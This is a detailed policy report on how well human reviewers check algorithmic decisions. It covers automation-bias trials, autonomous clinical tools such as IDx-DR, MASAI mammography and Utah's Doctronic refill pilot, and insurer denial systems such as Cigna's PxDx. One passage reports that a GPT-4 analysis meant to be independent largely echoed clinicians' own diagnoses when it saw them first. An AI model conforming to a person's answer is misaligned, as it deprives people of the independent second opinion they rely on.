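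An old problem in automation underlies these objections. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge when it is wrong. Green argues that this judgment is harder than the original prediction, and that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

Green's other charge is that oversight policies make flawed systems look safe and shift blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a poor investigation, although the chief had also admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. In Green's view, the officials who chose the system and the companies that supplied it were more responsible than the officers who used it.

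Green proposes that an agency be required to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports its planned form of oversight. The agency could use the system only after public review and approval. This puts the burden of proof on the organization, whereas most current rules are based on the assumption that the reviewer will cope. Green does not propose leaving the algorithm to decide alone.

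*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) is more hopeful. It calls the research results mixed, cites cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and looks for the conditions that make oversight effective. Green allows for some of this, calling possible improvement an open empirical question and citing a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often organizations can create good conditions in ordinary work. Green also objects to systems that are unjust even when accurate, such as some police surveillance. Better conditions would not answer that objection, and a skilled reviewer could make such systems easier to defend.

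### Trials of better review

One proposed remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 70 clinicians and a customized version of GPT-4 (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). Clinicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85 percent when the AI went first. The difference between the two orders could have been due to chance. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, so clinicians working with it did not clearly beat it in either order.

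The AI was also affected when the clinician answered first. In a sample of these cases, the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent, included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. To get an independent second opinion, the organization has to hide the human's answer from the AI as well.

Committing to an answer first can make people stubborn. When 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, those who had to record a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the tool afterwards, whether or not it was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) similarly warns that compulsory checks can become a formality or strengthen a person's attachment to an early mistake. In terms of the referral rule, judging first may raise both the catch rate and the rate of spoiled correct answers.

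Another common suggestion is to make users feel responsible for their decisions, which Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' professional society, can reduce automation bias. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested a version of this with 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw the AI's answer to each and could then revise their own. Those who read a statement that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.2 percent in the control group. Those who were reminded of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed were right 71.7 percent of the time.

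That is a large gain from a simple change, but it may not mean the physicians got better at catching errors. Those who received the reminders also agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, so much of the gain could have come from accepting good advice. When a physician and the AI gave the same answer, the software moved straight to the next case, so the method could not help when that answer was wrong. Liu and Wu also note that people may start to ignore the reminders over time.

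The way a machine presents its advice affects how accurate people are, though more explanation does not always help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Seeing only a diagnosis or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not clearly improve accuracy.

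Part of that advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave a bare diagnosis. The advantage disappeared when all three formats were equally right or wrong. Radiologists followed wrong step-by-step advice about 30 percent of the time, roughly as often as a wrong bare diagnosis. When the top answer on the ranked list was wrong, they chose it 63 to 80 percent of the time. In a separate experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong advice, while highlighting the relevant passages made no significant difference.

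*From Text to Trust* (2025) first tested showing people an AI's analysis in sequence or all at once while they predicted incomes and reoffending. Neither method significantly changed their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice. Showing only selected parts of the analysis did lead people to rely on the AI more appropriately. Some agencies require staff to write down a reason and get a supervisor's approval for each override, which Green lists as a practice that still needs evaluation. This rule makes agreeing with the AI easier than overriding it, so it could reduce good overrides along with bad ones. Requiring a reason for every decision would remove that imbalance but take more time.

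### What an organization can expect of a reviewer

A person who sees the machine's answer first, has only the file the machine used and rarely encounters an error will probably miss many of the errors that matter. An organization that has not measured its catch rate has no good reason to assume it is high. The rate will vary with the task, but the 20 to 46 percent in the mammography experiment is a more sensible starting point for planning than the near-perfect checking that many policies imply.

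Review is most likely to improve accuracy when the person is better than the machine at the cases they receive. That favors sending specialists the kinds of cases the machine handles poorly, rather than giving generalists a sample of everything. The reviewer also needs a way to check the answer that does not depend on the machine, such as the original scan, a phone call to the applicant or a colleague who has not seen the recommendation.

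Reviewers need time and authority, but these are not enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends adding cases known to be wrong to training and ensuring that overrides do not harm reviewers' careers when managers measure throughput. Those measures are reasonable, but the trials of remedies used small sets of cases in controlled settings, so they do not show that a reviewer would stay as careful after months of full queues.

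## Which clinical decisions stay with clinicians, and which have been released?

Clinicians still make most diagnoses and nearly all prescribing decisions, but since 2018 regulators and health services have let software take over a few narrow tasks. The evidence behind these changes ranges from a randomized trial with more than 100,000 women to a company's own count of how often its doctors agreed with its software.

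### What keeps a decision with a clinician

Licensing law sets the broadest limit. US state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), so a company whose software renews prescriptions on its own needs a waiver or a change in the law. Professional standards also set limits. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes, and Germany's screening program requires it. Payment rules also matter because few clinics will buy a test that nobody reimburses. The standard US billing code for a retinal exam read entirely by software took effect in 2021, three years after the first such product reached the market.

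Medical devices also have an *intended use*, a statement of what the product does, which patients it is for and who uses it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a device for that use only. If the FDA has authorized software to mark suspicious areas for a radiologist, its review does not cover a hospital's use of the software to report findings without a radiologist.

Much clinical software never goes through FDA review. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, and the agency explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised in January. The software must meet four conditions:

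- It does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace it.
- It shows the basis for its recommendation, so that the professional can judge it independently.

The revision loosened the third condition. The FDA used to object to software that gave a single recommendation instead of several options. It will now not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* explains that makers of software that interprets images or issues time-critical directives should still expect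 device regulation. Software for patients also generally counts as a device.

The exemption from FDA review relies heavily on clinicians being able to check the software's reasoning, but the maker does not have to submit evidence that clinicians do so. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that these checks catch errors, because seeing an AI's reasoning did not help radiologists reject wrong advice.

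### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend. In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which analyzes photographs of the retina in a primary care office and reports a result without a clinician interpreting the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorized in any field of medicine.

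Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. After a four-hour course, existing staff who had never photographed eyes took two pictures of each eye. The software checked the image quality, asked for new pictures if needed, and reported whether it had detected more than mild retinopathy. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, which expert readers in Wisconsin graded without seeing the software's results. An outside firm locked the software before the trial so that its maker could not change it during the trial.

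Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software caught 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After planned statistical adjustments, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom a test catches) was 87.2 percent, and its specificity (the share without it whom a test clears) was 90.7 percent.

Both figures beat the targets that the researchers had discussed with the FDA, 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. Sensitivity did so only narrowly, and its 95 percent confidence interval extends down to 81.8 percent. The trial therefore ruled out a sensitivity below 75 percent, the floor in its statistical test, but not one below the 85 percent target. The software caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found between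 33 and 73 percent of cases, measured against the same grading scale.

Several groups of patients still go to a specialist:

- **Patients with a positive result.** An eye specialist examines them and decides on treatment. In the trial, 65 of 238 positive results were false alarms, which this second examination would catch.
- **Patients whose images the software cannot read.** There were 33 of them in the trial, and 10 had the disease, so a clinic cannot safely treat an unreadable image as a clear one.
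- **Patients outside the intended use.** The authorization covers adults aged 22 or older with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial also excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters.

Patients whom the software wrongly clears have no such backup until their next exam. A clear result also does not rule out other eye diseases. In the trial, the software did not flag a possible sign of glaucoma in six patients because its makers had not designed it to look for that disease.

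This decision was released on good evidence. Before the authorization, the trial tested the software in the kind of clinic, and with the kind of staff and patients, that the authorization covers. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but outside contractors managed the data and monitored the sites. The FDA can restrict or withdraw the authorization, and a clinic can go back to referring every patient.

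Staffing was only part of the motive. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* lists a shortage of ophthalmologists among the obstacles to screening, along with patients who do not attend and doctors who do not refer them. For many patients, the realistic alternative to the software was no exam. The review also reports that the manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the software's results, an arrangement the review calls exceptional.

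### Breast screening with one reader or two

Double reading is expensive, and many countries are short of experienced breast radiologists. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists also used the software's output as decision support. About 90 percent of examinations needed only one reader, so 100 women required roughly 110 readings instead of 200. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the trial reduced reading workload by 44.2 percent.

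An interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found no sign that radiologists were detecting fewer cancers, and the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. The final results, published in 2026, added *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. These matter because they include the cancers that screening missed.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
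|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it narrowly did.

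The higher detection rate is harder to interpret because screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have come to light before the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more favorable because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was beneficial.

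A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial released only the second opinion. MASAI measured the results of the whole arrangement, including the errors that neither the software nor the radiologist caught. It did not measure how often the single reader caught the software's mistakes, which radiologists often missed in the experiment with planted errors, but the overall results are more useful for a decision about staffing.

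MASAI's results apply to the software version it used, Transpara 1.7. When Norwegian researchers compared two versions on past mammograms, the older one gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. With the older version, about 13 percent of those cancers would have had only one reader. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader even if the written rule stays the same, so a program would need to recheck the split after each update.

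Results from ordinary screening programs support the same conclusion, although these programs did not assign women at random. After Denmark's program introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and reading work fell by a third, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and the share of women called back for more tests was about the same.

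Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI without any radiologist, which MASAI did not. AI alone detected at least as many cancers as two radiologists did, within the study's margin, and so did one radiologist plus AI. This gives some support for removing the remaining radiologist as well.

Staffing pressure drove the interest in single reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists in screening programs and a workload that is expected to grow as guidelines extend screening to more age groups. That pressure does not weaken the evidence, since the trial measured harm to patients as well as time saved, but it could make the change hard to undo. A program can reinstate the rule requiring a second reader in a day, but it can follow the rule only if it still employs enough radiologists.

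### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it is highly confident that they are normal. It passes all others to a radiologist. The limit applies case by case, and the hospital can decide how cautiously the software clears images.

Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink in 2023 on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays and missed only one of the 446 with critical findings. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, about 8 percent of the total, so the saving in work was small. The radiologists' original reports had identified only 72 percent of the abnormal X-rays, but the radiologists were much less likely than the software to call a normal X-ray suspicious.

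The study was done after the software was certified, and it did not follow patients whose X-rays the software had reported alone. It supports a narrow release better than a broad one, because a hospital that loosened the setting to save more work would lose some of the sensitivity that justified the release. A hospital can reverse the change by sending all X-rays to radiologists again. This kind of software is sold mainly as a way to relieve overstretched radiology departments.

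### Prescription renewals in Utah

The screening tools identify people who need a specialist. Utah's pilot, which began in January 2026, lets software authorize treatment. The company Doctronic charges $4 to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or pill bottle. The software checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

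Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state refrains from enforcing certain licensing and professional conduct rules for 12 months. The list of about 190 eligible drugs leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the Office has said that kidney tests are relevant to renewing it.

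Physician review decreases in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first two limits as applying to each group of medicines separately, which would mean much more review. The agreement names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass marks. The first batch has only 250 renewals. Even if none were harmful, the true rate of harmful renewals could be as high as 1.2 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

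The evidence before launch was thin. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its software and clinicians chose matching treatment plans 99.2 percent of the time. The study covered new complaints, whereas the pilot concerns long-term medication. Doctronic also cited a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas of all but five Utah counties.

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. The state declined. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed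 its safety benchmarks.

The following month, the Office argued more broadly in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and that Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. If so, the pilot may be replacing a review that was partly a formality. But the Office conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not a recent blood test or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. The Office considered requiring access to patients' medical records but recommended only that Doctronic encourage it, partly because many Utah adults have no regular doctor.

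In the same memorandum, the Office proposed that Doctronic remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. IDx-DR's maker, by contrast, had accepted liability for the system's results.

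Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases. Doctronic has publicly cited 97 percent as its rate of agreement with doctors, but 91 percent is the better measure because the higher figure includes renewals that only the second physician approved.

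Neither figure is a catch rate. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the software had collected, so they could easily have missed anything it failed to ask about. Physicians considered 31 percent of the software's decisions not to renew too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder said the company could adjust it to approve more. That would change the referral threshold, so the earlier agreement figures would no longer describe the system in use.

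About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. From January through September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July, so the pilot was then testing a possible release of a decision that physicians still held.

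Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so this is formally the easiest of the changes to reverse. Some experts think the FDA should regulate Doctronic's software, but the agency has so far left the matter to Utah and has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). They cover first-time acne prescriptions, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Doctronic may only continue a treatment that a clinician chose, but Nolla Health's acne software will choose the treatment itself. It starts with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).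 The state also announced outside evaluators for its health care pilots. If they judge cases without seeing the software's recommendation and can consult the patient's full medical record, they could measure error rates, which Doctronic's agreement figures do not provide.

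## What happened to the rule that a doctor must deny a medical claim?

Many US states require a doctor to make the final decision when a health insurer refuses to pay for care on medical grounds. Rucker and Armstrong report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that a nurse can approve a request but cannot refuse one. California had such a rule, section 1367.01(e) of its Health and Safety Code, before its 2024 statute on software.

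The rule covers only refusals because they put the patient at greater risk. When an insurer approves a claim, it agrees with the doctor who examined the patient, so a second doctor would mostly protect the insurer's money. In a refusal, the insurer overrules that doctor, and the person who signs it has usually never met the patient. Many states require that person to have a medical license but leave other qualifications to the insurer. ProPublica has reported that an anesthesiologist can overrule a patient's oncologist.

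The rule also made refusals expensive. At Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, a doubtful bill typically went to a nurse and then to a *medical director*, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay for many small tests than to question them. This protected patients with small bills as long as a doctor's review remained expensive.

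### How PxDx worked

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", made these refusals cheap. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, developed it with a team. They listed the diagnoses that justified each of a set of common tests and treatments. The system then worked in four steps:

1. A doctor treats a patient and sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
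2. Software compares the two codes with the list and pays the bill automatically if they match.
3. If they do not match, the software marks the bill as not medically necessary and refers it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signs the refusal electronically, and Cigna sends a letter with the director's name on it.

On paper, this is a limit by direction, in which approvals are automatic and a doctor signs every refusal. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal Cigna records, that the company's doctors had refused more than 300,000 bills through PxDx over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each bill, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 bills in those two months.

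Former Cigna doctors said they signed the refusals in batches without opening patient files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Two of them said the cases lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Muney told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases, and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors. At five minutes a case, 300,000 reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 74 doctors full time for two months.

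The savings depended heavily on doctors signing refusals quickly. In 2014, Cigna was considering whether to add a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated in a presentation that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million in medical costs, or about $135 per refusal. An ordinary review, at a few hundred dollars, would have cost more than it saved. Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that the change would "create a negative customer experience", but it added the test.

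One patient's case shows that a doctor can make a real decision on a claim and still miss an error. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna used PxDx to deny the claim, and its doctor apparently made no real decision. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor did make one, but upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although a test is how a doctor would document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

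Few patients went that far. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

### What Cigna disputes

In an undated statement on its website, Cigna calls PxDx a simple way to pay doctors faster. The company says the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94 percent of the bills it checks automatically, and applies only after patients have received care. A doctor can resubmit a refused bill with a different diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not charge the patient for a refused service.

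The table separates what Cigna admits from what others have reported or alleged.

| Point | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna used PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary | Documented | Cigna (2025) admits this in its formal answer to a lawsuit |
| Doctors refused more than 300,000 bills in two months | Documented by reporters | Internal records, with former doctors confirming that the figures were refusals |
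| They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each | Disputed | Same records; Cigna calls the figure inaccurate |
| Doctors signed in batches without opening patient files | Alleged and disputed | Former staff and the lawsuit; Cigna says its doctors reviewed the claims |
| PxDx is an algorithm | Disputed | The lawsuit calls it one; Cigna calls it "simple sorting technology" |
| Cigna profited from the refusals | Disputed | Muney said PxDx had saved billions; Cigna says savings go to its clients |

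Cigna gives its fullest account of the doctors' role in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarizes its case. According to Cigna, medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and approved the denial if they agreed with it. Even by Cigna's account, the doctors worked largely from information the software had already compared, so they had little basis for overriding it.

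Cigna also argues that PxDx identified bills the company had a right to refuse. That may be true of most of them, since a code-matching rule can apply a coverage policy accurately, but nobody has published a catch rate or an error rate for PxDx. However accurate the software is, the physician-denial rule still requires a doctor to make the decision.

A former executive who helped conceive the program said that colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone" and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. If the former staff are right about the signatures, PxDx is a case of erosion rather than release. Cigna chose the system deliberately, but it kept doctors' names on the letters instead of announcing, with evidence, that doctors were no longer needed.

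### The lawsuit and the official inquiries

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023 and want to represent everyone whose claims it denied through PxDx. In their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that Cigna's plans promised a decision "by a Medical Director" and that the software made it instead. Cigna replied that its medical directors did make the decisions, because they signed them.

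The judge rejected that defense in March 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge found that Cigna's reading contradicted the plain language of the plan because it would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of section 1367.01(e), since a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

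This ruling is preliminary. At that stage a judge generally has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, including the 1.2-second figure. The judge did dismiss the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. Three of the six named patients also lost their claims about PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated under oath that the company had not used it on their bills and they offered no evidence to the contrary.

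A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another patient from the case in August 2026, leaving two, only one of whom still has a claim under California law. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed October 29, 2026 as the deadline for the patients to ask to represent a class. The court has set the trial for November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut.

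Official inquiries have produced less. ProPublica reported that by May 2023 a US House committee had asked Cigna for documents, including any analysis of whether PxDx was legal. Two bodies that accredit insurers had opened investigations, and several state regulators wanted to examine PxDx more closely. In 2024, ProPublica reported in an article quoted in Angry Bear's *Click and close* that the committee's chair was still monitoring the matter and the Labor Department was still examining such practices.

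State examiners had seen PxDx letters before the news reports. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Report of CIGNA Health Management, Inc* (2022) made only one recommendation specific to PxDx, that Cigna move a paragraph containing a web link within its denial letters. The department fined the company $8,500 for other faults, such as late decisions and missing information about appeals.

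The Delaware Department of Insurance later examined Cigna for the period from January 2022 to March 2024, which includes the two months in the news reports. Examiners sampled 113 of 1,089 medical and surgical claims that Cigna had reviewed after treatment and refused, and found no violations, according to the department's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025). A total of 1,089 refusals is small for 27 months, so it may not have included PxDx refusals. The department also cited Cigna 42 times for deciding appeals too late. Examiners can easily check the date on a letter, but they need internal records to tell how long a doctor spent on a case.

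### nH Predict and the 1 percent target

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is more about the reviewers' authority than their speed. The software estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving the hospital, for example in a nursing home that provides rehabilitation. UnitedHealth acquired the software in 2020 when it bought naviHealth for more than $1 billion.

The health news outlet STAT, citing internal documents, reported that managers set a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. UnitedHealth has said it uses the algorithm only as "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

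For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee who added even one day would miss it. If it applied to an average, the employee would have to offset a longer stay for one patient with shorter stays for others. Either way, an employee with plenty of time to read the file might still have had little freedom to depart from the software's figure.

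The families of two deceased patients sued in Minnesota in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override doctors' decisions and wrongly deny care. The court ruled that federal Medicare law barred several of their state-law claims. But it let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken the terms of its own coverage documents (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). Those documents stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026).

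In March 2026, the court granted all or part of the families' requests for documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The case was still at the evidence stage at a September hearing, when the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the families until October 14 to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The court has not ruled on whether the 1 percent goal existed or affected anyone's care.

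Both lawsuits have survived partly because the insurers promised in writing that a clinician would decide. An insurer could respond by giving its clinicians a larger role or, where the law allows, by removing the promise from its documents.

### What the newer rules require

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits, to decide medical necessity based on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other appropriate professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal. In guidance published that February, CMS said that a plan may use software to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. The plan must first reassess the patient's condition.

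California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar requirements to state-regulated plans. The physician or other health professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances. The statute covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", and Cigna describes the PxDx process as working through software, so it would not matter whether PxDx is an algorithm.

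Other states have passed their own versions. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and to exercise independent medical judgment. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 815, bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, wholly or partly.

Medicare's WISeR pilot also requires a clinician to confirm each refusal, but it pays the private companies that run the reviews a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. This gives the companies a reason to refuse more requests and to spend less on each review. Similar incentives exist outside Medicare. EviCore, the largest firm that reviews requests for insurers, has told them it can deliver a 3-to-1 return on investment, according to ProPublica.

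### Would these rules have stopped batch signing?

| Rule | Who must decide a refusal | What that person must consider | Minimum time | Who gains financially from a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1367.01(e) | Physician or competent health professional | Not specified in that clause | None | Insurer, or an employer that funds its own plan |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Physician or other professional with relevant expertise | History, doctor's recommendations, clinical notes | None | Insurer, which receives a fixed payment per member |
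| California SB 1120 | Physician or competent health professional | Provider's recommendation, clinical history, individual circumstances | None | Insurer |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director | The individual case, with independent judgment | None | Insurer |
| WISeR | Clinician | Patient's records, against Medicare's criteria | None | Medicare and the review company |

The older California rule was in force when Cigna used PxDx, but it did not prevent Cigna from doing so. Cigna could argue that a signature satisfied the rule, because the clause specified who had to decide but not what that person had to read. The judge's interpretation would prohibit the kind of batch signing the patients describe, but it came more than a decade after Cigna adopted the system.

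SB 1120 and the Medicare Advantage rules make that argument much harder to defend. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in 10 seconds cannot have considered 50 clinical histories. Arizona prohibits the practice even more directly by requiring individual review. WISeR's required medical review would also rule it out, although the payment gives companies a reason to keep each review as short as CMS allows.

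An insurer could still comply while changing little. When a bill arrives with two codes and no medical record, the insurer might cite SB 1120's phrase "as applicable" to argue that there was no history to consider. It could also attach a software-written summary to each case and have the doctor open it for 20 seconds. No rule in the table sets a minimum review time or a workload cap, though several US rules set deadlines for decisions. An insurer with too few doctors therefore risks a penalty for deciding late but seldom for rushing reviews.

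Requiring a doctor to read the file would not remove the pressure to work quickly. Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna until 2022, described this pressure in ordinary reviews outside PxDx. In these reviews, a nurse had already prepared the case and the wording of a refusal. Doctors could paste in that wording and move on, which staff called "click and close", according to excerpts in HEALTH CARE un-covered. Cigna sent more than 70 doctors a monthly dashboard comparing their output. Another former medical director said that refusing a request was much quicker than approving it. Cigna has portrayed Day as a disgruntled former employee.

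These rules would be even less effective against the 1 percent target at UnitedHealth, because they regulate the basis for a coverage decision but not how managers evaluate the people who make it. An employee could read the whole file, record the patient's circumstances and still choose the date closest to the software's projection. To prevent this, a rule would have to bar insurers from judging reviewers by how closely they follow the software.

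State laws also leave out many patients. Most Americans with employer health insurance are in plans the employer funds itself. Federal law governs these plans and largely shields them from state insurance rules, so SB 1120 and Arizona's law generally do not protect their members. For them, the wording of the plan may matter more than the state's physician-denial law.

Enforcing the rule depends on evidence that insurers already collect. Cigna's monthly scorecards showed how fast each medical director cleared PxDx cases, but the public learned those figures from journalists. Insurers could give regulators the same records, and logs showing whether the doctor opened the patient's file, at little extra expense.

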